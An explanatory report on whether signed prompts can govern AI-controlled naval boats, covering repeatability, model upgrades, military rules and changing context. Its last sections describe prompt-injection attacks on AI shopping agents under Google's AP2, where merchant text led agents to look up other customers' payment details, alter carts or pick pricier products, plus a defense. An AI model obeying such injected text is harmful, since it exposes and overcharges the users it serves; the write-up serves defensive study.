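In He's speed test, a server took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 short requests normally, 55 seconds with the fixed order of addition, and 42 seconds after some improvements. Larger systems can slow down more. Zhao and colleagues measured reductions of up to 74% in the text a server produced per second. *LLM-42* reports that on shared servers, a single request that needs repeatable output can slow the whole batch by 56%.

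Faster methods followed in 2026, including CoRun, by Zhao and colleagues. CoRun keeps most of the standard calculations and holds the batch at a constant size by filling empty places with dummy entries. It also processes each new prompt separately. On three large models, it produced 15–324% more text per second than the fixed-order method. In a short test with 32 prompts per model, its output was the same whether a prompt ran alone or in a full batch. This held even with random sampling at temperature 0.6, because the seed was fixed. The method suits busy servers, since nearly all the work goes into dummy entries when only one request is active.

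Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces of different sizes or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began with the same text. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) therefore define deterministic inference for the whole system. For a fixed model and deployment, two requests with the same prompt and the same random-number generator state must produce bit-for-bit identical scores at every position.

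They tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, against this definition. With Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, both versions of that mode failed all 90 comparisons in which only the size of the prompt's pieces changed. A mismatch in the scores can change the chosen token, and therefore the output, but doesn't always. Their own program, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and computer-checked proofs support its design. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode but slower than the standard programs, and it runs on only one graphics processor.

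A navy can therefore have repeatable output if it keeps the hardware and software fixed and accepts some loss of speed. Qin and colleagues point out that repeatability does not guarantee quality, since a program that always returned zero would meet their definition.

### Repeated runs in military scenarios

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put each of 9,514 prompts to eight language models five times, which gave about 380,000 responses. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers made the prompts by varying the country that the model was advising and some of the wording. Half of the scenarios concern escalation. In one, an enemy has destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes, and the model has to recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force,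 or the threat or use of nuclear force.

All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and on 11%, its answers ranged from no escalation to a nuclear option.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options | Nuclear options as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
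| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% | 13.2% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% | 8.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% | 9.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% | 15.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% | 9.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% | 20.3% |

Nearly all of the nuclear answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 2% of its answers. Gemini did so most often even though it was the most consistent model, so a model's consistency doesn't show that it is restrained.

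Agreement among all five runs is a strict standard. A model that gives the same answer 85% of the time will give it in all five runs only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). At least four of the five runs agreed on 67% of the escalation prompts. Agreement among all five was higher on other subjects, at 65% for arms control and 99% for whether a country should acquire nuclear weapons.

The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the researchers ran the models at temperature 1 and also shuffled the answer options before every run to cancel out any preference for particular positions. The five inputs were therefore not byte-identical, and a signature on one would not have verified on the others. The models had only a mild preference for certain positions, with each of the five positions receiving between 16.5% and 22.7% of a model's escalation answers, against an expected 20%. The order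 could still have changed some close decisions. The format was also artificial, with a single multiple-choice question and no chance to ask for more information. There were no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows whether experts would have been more consistent.

An earlier military study did keep the input identical. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) asked five models for advice in a fictional US-China crisis over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words, 20 times per simulation. A program compared the answers by meaning and scored each pair from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). Replacing words with synonyms typically produced a score of 0.08, and the researchers treated scores of 0.25 or more as evidence of some difference in meaning.

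All five models exceeded that level at temperature 1, and the OpenAI models the researchers retested still exceeded it at 0.2. In one pair of answers from GPT-4, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more troops for now. The second proposed spending $200 million to speed up delivery of automated defense systems and letting crews use flares and sound cannons. These models are now old, and an automatic score is a rough measure of meaning, but sampling alone made these two answers differ in substance.

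### What 300 successful rehearsals show

Before signing, the officials might ask for rehearsals of the mission. Suppose a boat faces one decision in each of 300 independent rehearsals and never takes an unacceptable action. By the earlier rule for perfect test records, q ≈ 3 / n, its true failure rate could still be about 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a mission of 1,000 decisions would have about ten failures on average, and only about one such mission in 23,000 would have none.

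The 1% is only an upper limit, and the true failure rate might be zero. It might also be 0.1%, in which case a boat would have a 74% chance of passing all 300 rehearsals and would then fail about once in 1,000 decisions. To be confident that the chance of any failure in a mission of 1,000 decisions is at most 5%, the officials would need about 58,000 rehearsals without a failure.

Like the earlier rule, these figures assume that the rehearsals resemble the real mission. They also assume that observers notice every failure, that the model and settings stay the same, and that the rehearsals are independent. The last assumption is easy to get wrong. A team that runs 60 scenarios five times each has 300 results, but if the outcome depends mostly on the scenario, the team learns little more than it would from 60 runs. The upper limit then rises to about 5%, or 50 failures in 1,000 decisions.

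If a model takes an unacceptable action in one out of five runs of a scenario, rehearsing that scenario only once has an 80% chance of missing it. Good rehearsals therefore need many scenarios and, when sampling is on, several runs of each.

### Whether deterministic computation solves the problem

One could reply that this is a technical fault that can be fixed. With deterministic software and a fixed seed, the action becomes a function of the complete input, as it was for the signed rudder command. The officials could then rehearse the mission and know that the boats would repeat what they did in rehearsal.

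The boats would repeat it only if they received the same complete input again. The mission file would be the same, but the rest of the context would differ. Even ten sensor readings with 100 possible values each allow 10²⁰ combinations, while twenty boats each making one decision per second would make about 630 million decisions in a year. If the context includes the date and time, no input occurs twice.

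Small changes in the input can have the same effect as a random draw. Shrivastava and colleagues also wrote 20 versions of their prompt with the same meaning and ran each at temperature 0. The advice still differed in meaning, and for most models it differed about as much as when an identical prompt was run at temperature 0.2. On a boat, a slightly different radar reading could change a close decision, just as a rounding error can.

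If the system is deterministic, officials who repeat one scenario 300 times with the same input get the same result every time, so they learn no more than they would from one run. The failure rate is then the share of situations in which the boat fails, and estimating it still takes as many different scenarios as before.

Deterministic software is still worth having. After an incident, investigators could reproduce the decision by feeding the recorded input back into the model, then change one detail at a time to find out what caused it. Engineers could also confirm that a repair works on the input that exposed the fault. But if several identical boats did receive the same input and the action was wrong, all of them would take it, whereas with separate random draws some might not.

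## What happens to an approved prompt when the model changes

Suppose the navy replaces the boats' language model with a newer version and leaves the mission file alone. The signature still verifies, but the boats' actions now come from P(a | W′, R, p, c), where W′ is the new weights. The officials tested the old weights, W, in their rehearsals.

Tests of individual questions show that new model versions get worse at some things their predecessors did well, even though they usually score higher on average. The higher average can make the replacement look harmless.

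### The same prompts on three versions of GPT

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, sent 900 test questions to three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the requests. They put each question to each model 50 times, which gave 135,000 responses. Of the questions, 500 tested graduate-level knowledge (SuperGPQA), 100 were olympiad mathematics problems (Omni-MATH hard), and 300 tested whether answers met exact requirements in the instructions (IFBench).

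The repeated runs let them separate the effect of a new version from run-to-run variation. Suppose the old version is right in 40 of 50 runs and the new one in 25. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap this wide if the version makes no difference. In that case the 65 correct answers are scattered at random over the 100 runs, and the chance that exactly k of them belong to the old version is

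P(k) = C(50, k) · C(50, 65 − k) / C(100, 65)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Adding up the chances of all splits at least as uneven as 40 to 25 gives a p-value of about 0.003.

Among hundreds of questions, some will have low p-values by chance. Xu and Wu therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one, in position i, that is no greater than 0.05 · i / m. The procedure flags the question with that p-value and every question before it. On average, at most 5% of the flagged questions should be false alarms. To count a question as changed, they also required its success rate to move by at least 20 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 50% would be large enough.

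As a further check, they pooled the 100 results for each question, randomly divided them between the two versions, and reran the procedure, repeating this 1,000 times for each comparison. In at least 95% of these shuffles, no question counted as changed, so chance explains very little of what they found.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Reliably better | Reliably worse | Total changed |
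|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% | 23.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% | 19.7% |
| 5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 12.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% | 24.0% |
| 5.5 to Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% | 15.6% |
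| 5.4 to Sol | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.4 to Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 24.0% |

Results changed reliably on 12–24% of the questions, and every comparison included both improvements and declines. In the six comparisons where the average rose, results still got reliably worse on 4.4–8.3% of the questions. An official who looked only at the averages would have approved those upgrades without learning of the declines.

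IFBench is the closest of the three tests to a signed order, since it measures whether a model does exactly what the text requires. Sol followed 13.3% of the test's instructions less reliably than GPT-5.5 did. Most of the decline was in formatting, as the average fell by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when the scoring ignored surface differences in format. A human reader might not mind such lapses, but on a boat, the program that translates the output into a command may reject or misread a line in the wrong format.

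A quick retest would have missed many of the losses. Across the nine comparisons, Xu and Wu found 202 cases in which performance on a question got reliably worse. When they compared one randomly chosen run from each model, 115 of those cases (57%) showed either no change or an apparent improvement.

These are benchmark questions, not military decisions. The researchers screened eleven tests and chose ones with many questions that the models answered correctly only some of the time. They left out well-known tests such as MMLU-Pro because the models' answers varied too little. A model's clear-cut decisions on a boat would presumably change less often than its answers to these questions did, while close decisions might change as often. The researchers also finished one model's runs before starting the next, so a temporary fault in OpenAI's service could look like a difference between versions.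 SuperGPQA includes four military science questions, on which the average score went from 54.5% to 27.0% and then to 43.0%, but four questions are far too few to support a conclusion.

### Moving a prompt to a new model

The effect of an upgrade depends on the prompt as well as the model. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave successive models the same two prompts for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. On one of their data sets, moving the first prompt from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human graders from 55.8% to 35.6%. The same upgrade raised agreement for the second prompt, which has the model work through a list of questions, from 39.0% to 45.1%. A navy could therefore find that one mission file works better with a new model and another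 works worse.

Agreement with human graders can also fall and then rise from one model version to the next. With the second prompt, Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the graders 47.9% of the time, its successor Qwen3-8B 15.2%, and the next version 56.4%. Yu and colleagues used temperature 0 and ran each Gemini Flash model three times. Agreement rates barely changed between runs, so random variation does not explain the differences between versions, at least for Gemini.

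Companies that depend on language models deal with this by rewriting their prompts. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe their company's product, Tursio, which turns plain-language questions into database queries and makes an average of 33 model calls per question. The company developed its prompts on GPT-4-32k, which passed every test with them. With the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Both newer models sometimes misread a column named TIMES_LATE as a measure of time. GPT-4.1 also left out steps that GPT-4-32k had inferred, such as sorting results by date when a user asked about a trend. OpenAI had warned in its guide to GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less strongly.

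Tursio had adjusted its prompts until GPT-4-32k passed, so that model's perfect score is a somewhat unfair baseline. An approved mission file is in the same position, because its writers will have revised it until the boats behaved well in rehearsal. Tursio got back to 100% on GPT-4.1 with longer prompts that spelled out rules the old model had not needed. A navy that did this would have a new mission file, and the old signature would not verify on it. If officials keep the signed text after an upgrade, the boats may behave differently, and restoring the old behavior may require signing a different text.

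Testers could save work if they knew in advance which decisions an upgrade would spoil. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested possible warning signs on five upgrades of small models with public weights: the new model's confidence in its answer, and several measures of how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics, while the measures of change helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No sign was best for every upgrade, and combining them rarely helped. In one example, nothing about a question on the loudest animal on Earth would have led a tester to check it first, but Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and Qwen3 answered "howler monkey".

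If the upgrade happens mid-mission, the new model must also work from the old one's notes, which are part of the context c. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small models from different families, Llama and Qwen, write notes on 48 invented histories and answer questions from each other's notes. Accuracy shifted by +9.91 or −13.28 percentage points, depending on which model took over from which. When the models stored facts in a fixed format instead, the swap made almost no difference. Most of the loss came from facts the first model left out of its notes, which the second could not recover by rereading them. Rewriting the notes without the original history never brought the new model back to 90% of its normal performance. The boats could reduce this problem by keeping their raw sensor logs and recording vessel numbers and warnings in fixed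 fields.

### Knight Capital's reused flag

In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital had a failure of this kind that did not involve AI. It lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because one of its servers still ran old code that gave a new order a different meaning. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in its 2013 order against the firm.

Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that began on August 1, 2012. Orders meant for the program carried a flag, a marker in the order's data that switched the new code on. The programmers reused a flag that had once activated Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

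When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which was supposed to stop once a customer's order was filled. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that counted filled shares and had not retested Power Peg, so it kept sending orders after that point. The system made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers, so the flag activated Power Peg there too.

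At Knight, eight servers running two versions of a program received identical data, so a signature on each order, including the flag, would have verified on all eight. In the CrowdStrike failure, the program stayed the same and received new data.

Both of Knight's mistakes could happen again with the boats. If nineteen boats receive a new model and the twentieth is out of radio contact, the same mission file will run on two different models, and every boat will still report a valid signature. If the officials have rewritten the file for the new model, going back to the old model will pair it with a file that nobody has rehearsed on it. Knight's engineers could at least read both versions of the code and find that the flag had one definite meaning in each. Two versions of a language model may differ only in how often they choose each action, and no one can determine that by inspecting the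 weights.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

The navy would know about an upgrade it carried out itself, but a customer who reaches a model over the internet may not know when the model changes, because the provider decides which weights a model name refers to. Some providers offer both a general name, which switches to newer versions automatically, and dated names for fixed versions.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy in identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The share of programming answers that would run as given fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The code itself had not become that much worse, but software that ran the answers directly would have stopped working. A program that used the plain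 name "gpt-4" moved to the June version without the customer changing anything.

A customer who stores the model's weights can detect a replacement by computing their digest, and attestation can extend this check to a remote server if the provider supports it. Other customers have to rely on the model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares answers from commercial services with answers from trusted copies of the same models. If texts from one source resemble each other more than they resemble texts from the other, the sources probably differ. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 services offering Llama models produced answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released. Quantization or other settings, rather than replaced weights, could explain the differences, and the test cannot always distinguish these causes.

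This method needs a trusted copy of the model, which customers of OpenAI or Anthropic don't have. They can instead record the answers to a set of test questions at the time of approval and repeat the questions later. If an update reliably changes the answers to 12% of questions, the lowest rate that Xu and Wu found, a random set of 36 questions has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.88³⁶ is about 0.01. At 50 runs per question, one check would take 1,800 requests, which is affordable for most organizations. Smaller updates would need more questions, and a provider that recognized the questions could send them to the old model. A detected change may also not affect the decisions that matter, so the customer would still have to check whether it does.

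### Keeping the old version

Many organizations try to avoid these problems by version pinning, or tying a system to one exact version of a model. A customer of a remote service requests a dated version by name and trusts the provider to supply it. An organization that runs its own copy can sign the weights and have the software reject any others. Either way, the tests done before approval still apply to the model in use, as long as the settings also stay fixed.

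Providers eventually retire old versions. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down GPT-4-32k. Tripathi and colleagues report that Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview, which OpenAI later retired with three months' notice. Three months may be enough for a software company with a good test suite, but it is a short time to rehearse a mission that involves weapons, and the customer does not choose when the notice period begins.

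A navy that holds its own copy of the weights can ignore such deadlines, but keeping the same weights also keeps their faults. If someone discovers a radio message that reliably diverts the boats' model from its task, every boat remains vulnerable until the navy retrains or replaces the model, which changes the weights. The software that runs the model also needs security updates, which can slightly alter the model's output. In both cases, the navy has to choose between keeping a tested system with a known fault and deploying a repaired one that has had less testing.

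Pinning does not remove dependence on the supplier either, and this became a legal dispute in the United States in 2026. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

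In August, a federal court in California had ruled the other way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the September case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

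Any supplier can influence how its model behaves, both while training it and while running it for a customer. A company that runs the model can change the weights, settings or hidden prompts at any time, while the customer's signed prompt stays valid. Keeping a signed copy of the model on government computers prevents those changes, but it does not remove the company's influence from training. If the model has learned to refuse certain orders, or to carry out others too readily, a signature on the weights preserves that tendency.

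The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several vendors. These orders would let the government control each change of model, but they also make such changes more frequent.

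### Which changes should void an approval

A digest reveals any change to a signed file, but people still have to decide which changes need new approval. If every change needs it, a navy may put off urgent repairs. If only large changes need it, someone has to judge which changes are large before anyone has tested the new version.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the American military's rules. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The boats would qualify if their model could choose which vessel to use force against. Such a system generally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts it into use. A modified version needs both reviews again if it differs substantially from the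 approved one in any of five respects and so falls outside the scope of the earlier approval:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its operating environments
- its targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

The directive doesn't say how large a difference must be to count as substantial, and it mentions neither prompts nor model weights. Replacing the boats' model would seem to change their algorithms, but a program manager could argue that a minor update stays within the approved scope. Xu and Wu's results are a reason to demand test evidence for that claim, because even the upgrade that changed the least altered the outcome on 12% of the questions. A new mission file that sends the boats to very different waters or adds a new class of target can also trigger a review, even if the model stays the same.

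Any change made after a system's initial operational tests must undergo "appropriate" testing to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded, even if the change doesn't require a senior review. If the change creates a new operating state, testers may have to examine the system's behavior in that state. If it alters the state transition matrix, which describes how the system can move between states, they may have to test the whole system again. Engineers can compare this matrix before and after an update to conventional control software, and the boats' navigation software might have one. A language model has no comparable list of states and transitions, so testers would have to run it to look for new behavior.

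The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a system quickly when it behaves in unintended ways. This is sensible, but each correction to a language model may also change other behavior that the testers had accepted.

Some systems are exempt from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vessels by engaging equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the review by 2019 under the 2012 version of the directive. Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported a congressional watchdog's finding that the department does not always follow its other AI rules closely. A strict rule about model changes would therefore be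 of limited use without a technical check that stops an unapproved version from starting.

The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It said the update should ensure the adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but gave no rule for when a changed system needs a new review. It also set a 120-day deadline for standard methods of testing national security AI, including methods for checking systems already in service. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of a rapid revision if the new text sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

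The 90 days ended on September 3. In late July, while the update was still pending, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. As of December 5, 2026, the January 2023 directive appears to be the latest public version, although the department may have prepared a revision without releasing it. Meanwhile, the department has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On December 2, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials had set deadlines for organizing a new command, which Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

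*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the revision should classify software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A new version of that software, including a model update, would then be a modification of a weapon, even if the boats and their guns stayed the same.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), interprets it to cover existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, or modifies after an earlier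 review. Although the United States is not a party to the protocol, Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the military modifies an autonomous weapon.

An updated model may raise a new legal question even if its stated function is the same. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. Suppose the old model mistook a fishing boat for an armed vessel once in 10,000 encounters, and the new one does so once in 500. The earlier legal conclusion relied on evidence about the old model that doesn't apply to the new one. A legal review of the new version would need fresh test results for such encounters, because this error could become more common even if the model's average performance improved.

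Civil aviation has a more precise rule for deciding when data and software need approval together. *DO-178C* (2011), the software standard that aviation authorities in the United States and Europe recognize, covers files that influence a program's behavior without changing its code. It calls them parameter data items. A manufacturer can verify such a file separately from the program only if four conditions hold:

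1. Tests have shown that the program correctly handles every file that fits a defined structure and set of attributes.
2. The program copes safely with files that do not fit.
3. The manufacturer can verify all behavior that results from the file's contents.
4. The records allow the manufacturer to manage the file separately.

If any condition fails, the manufacturer has to verify the file and the program together. The distinction is useful for navigation databases, which airlines receive in new versions every 28 days. Nobody recertifies the aircraft's software each time, because a new runway or radio frequency is an ordinary value in a known format.

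A mission file written in plain language fails the first condition because its possible contents have no defined structure that testers could cover. It also fails the third because nobody can verify everything a language model might do in response. By aviation's standard, the officials would have to approve the mission file and the model as a pair, and a change to either would void the approval. The boats' charts could still receive routine updates under separate approval if only conventional navigation software used them. If the charts also went into the model's context, they would fail the conditions too.

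The navy could enforce this by putting the digests of the model and its settings into the signed mission file, so that the boats' software would not start with anything else. After a security repair to the serving software, testers might show that the scores are bit-for-bit identical on a large set of recorded inputs, and the officials could sign again the same day. New weights would require new rehearsals, with repeated runs of the close decisions. The drawback is that a boat needing an urgent repair at sea would have to stay out of action until enough key holders had signed.

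## How the situation a system meets changes what a signed prompt does

Even if the navy ties the mission file to one model and one set of runtime settings, fixing W, R and p in the formula a ~ P(a | W, R, p, c), the context c changes throughout the mission. Most of that context, including sensor reports, radio calls, tool results and the model's own notes, does not exist when the officials sign.

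The signed file can be a tiny part of what the model processes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents produce several hundred thousand tokens per run, on average, on some long programming and research tasks. A 3,000-token mission file would be about one percent of such a run.

The model receives the file and all this other text as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data. In a database, by contrast, programmers can make sure that a customer's entry never runs as a command, as David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Developers label each part of the model's text with its source, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models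 infer who wrote a passage more from how it sounds than from its label.

### Four changes in the context

Suppose a fishing boat keeps heading for the closed zone after one of the navy's boats has warned it. Any of these changes could alter the navy boat's next action, even though the signed file stays the same:

| Change | Example | What the officials would want |
|---|---|---|
| A true new fact | The crew radios that the engine has failed, and it has | The boat holds back and reports a vessel in distress |
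| A false fact | A smuggler sends the same message with a working engine | The boat checks the claim before relying on it |
| An injected instruction | A stranger's message, written like an order from headquarters, tells the boat to leave | The boat stays and reports the message |
| A lost instruction | The boat's software shortens a long record and drops the order to warn first | The boat still warns first |

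The model may be unable to tell a true claim from a false one. If the fishing crew and the smuggler send the same words and the sensor readings are the same, then c is identical in both cases, and so is the probability of every action. Training cannot change this. The model can respond differently only if the context differs, for example if it includes a camera image of the wake from a running engine in one case but not the other.

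### Signed purchases in the Agent Payments Protocol

Researchers have measured the effects of false facts and injected instructions in a system that signs its records at every step. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 for AI agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, describe three signed records for each purchase, which the protocol calls mandates:

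1. The intent mandate states the user's goal in ordinary words, such as a brand of running shoe and a size. The user signs it.
2. The cart mandate lists the goods and prices. The agent assembles the cart from merchants' listings, and the chosen merchant signs it.
3. The payment mandate authorizes a particular card or account for that cart. The user's digital wallet signs it.

Banks and merchants can check that the right parties signed and that nobody altered a record. But the agent chooses goods by processing product descriptions, and merchants can put any text in those.

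Louck and colleagues ran Google's sample software unmodified, with 51 fictional customers. They assumed that the user, the agent and the wallet were honest, and that one merchant was not. They then tested three families of attack, all of them in the merchant's text:

| Attack family | What it changes | Kind of text | Success rate | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | The agent looks up another customer's payment details | Command | 90% | 50 |
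| Branded Whisper | The cart gains an item, a higher price or a different payee | Command | 56% | 50 |
| Selection Whisper | The agent picks a more expensive product than the request needs | Factual claim | 73.3% | 90 |

The altered carts still passed every check in the protocol. In the third family, the cart was even accurate, since it listed a real product at its displayed price.

The first two rates are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the sample software's default model, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The third attack succeeded 23.3% of the time on the older model. The researchers also reworded their attacks over several rounds and reported the rates from the last round, whereas Vault Whisper had started at 32% and Branded Whisper at 14%. The rates therefore show what a persistent attacker can achieve against small, cheap models, not how often an ordinary shop misleads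 an agent.

### Why a factual claim is harder to refuse than a command

Developers can train models to reject commands that don't belong in a product description, such as a command to look up a stranger's card, and some have done so successfully. Selection Whisper makes a claim about which products are in stock or which product replaced another, without giving any command, and the agent's own reasoning then leads it to the more expensive product. An agent that rejected all such claims couldn't shop, because true information about stock arrives in the same way.

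Louck and colleagues found that recent Claude Opus models complied in 3.3% to 4.4% of 90 scenarios when the merchant's text contained an instruction for the agent to promote a product. When the text contained a factual reason instead, 27 model versions from six organizations acted on it 71.8% of the time on average. The comparison is rough because the scenarios and the sets of models differed.

More capable models were not reliably safer. All 17 Google models in the main test were vulnerable to Selection Whisper, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.1%. GPT-5.5 chose the promoted product 41.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 1.2%. Opus 5 tended to check availability with the merchant, suggest a third product or decline to recommend the unfamiliar brand. A model can therefore try to verify a claim before relying on it, but a buyer can't tell from the price or the maker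 which models do this.

The assistant's response also depends on how a claim reaches it. Google's consumer assistant rejected one of the false claims in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched the same sentence from a web page, it acted on the claim in all twelve trials. The samples are small, but a page without the claim never changed the recommendation.

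The rates from shopping don't transfer to the boats, but the same difficulty exists there. A boat's model might reject a stranger's order to open fire but believe a false report that a fishing boat is carrying explosives, because the report contains no order and the mission file tells the boats to look for hostile intent. The model could therefore apply the signed orders faithfully and still take the wrong action.

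### What a defense can block and what it can only refer to the user

Louck and colleagues' defense, A-VIP, relies mainly on comparing records with one another rather than judging the merchant's text. It has a separate method for each family of attack.

A-VIP counters Vault Whisper by taking the customer's identity from the login session, so the agent cannot name anyone else's account. The agent receives a single-use token for one cart and one merchant. To counter Branded Whisper, the software saves each listing when the agent displays it. It then rejects a cart if a product was not on display, a price or payee has changed, the quantity exceeds the request, or the total doesn't match the items. In the tests, these checks blocked both families of attack without rejecting any legitimate purchase.

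The same checks accepted all 68 carts from successful Selection Whisper attacks. This was correct for checks of this kind, because the carts contained no inconsistencies. The only remaining sign of an attack was the price, so A-VIP asks the user to confirm whenever the agent chooses a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule would have triggered a confirmation request for all 68 carts.

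The rule also triggers needless confirmation requests. The researchers tested it on 24 honest requests for which the more expensive product was the right choice. It triggered a confirmation request in all 16 cases where the user had set no budget, and in none of the eight where the user had. Louck and colleagues conclude that a budget removes the needless questions without weakening the protection. Under their rule, though, a switch to a more expensive product within the budget would not trigger a question either, so the budget limits the loss but leaves the false claim undetected. The rule also fails if the user approves the requests without thinking, or if the merchant prices the promoted product as low as the alternative.

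Google's security document for AP2 acknowledges that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible". AP2 relies instead on limits in the signed records, such as a maximum amount or a list of permitted payees. The sample agent in these tests left those limits empty.

Software on a boat could make similar comparisons, such as checking that the vessel number in a command matches a real radar track. This check would not catch a false report about a real vessel, because the records would agree. A second sensor might contradict the report, or the boat could ask a human officer, who would face the same problem as the shopper and have less time to solve it.

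### Text that shapes a record before anyone signs it

Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, analyzed all of AP2 version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. They found that AP2's signatures protect a record once it is signed, but not the catalog data, tool results and messages between agents that shape it beforehand. They listed 48 threats and rated eight of them "high" in at least one type of deployment. No complete public AP2 system existed, so they built their own and demonstrated all eight on it.

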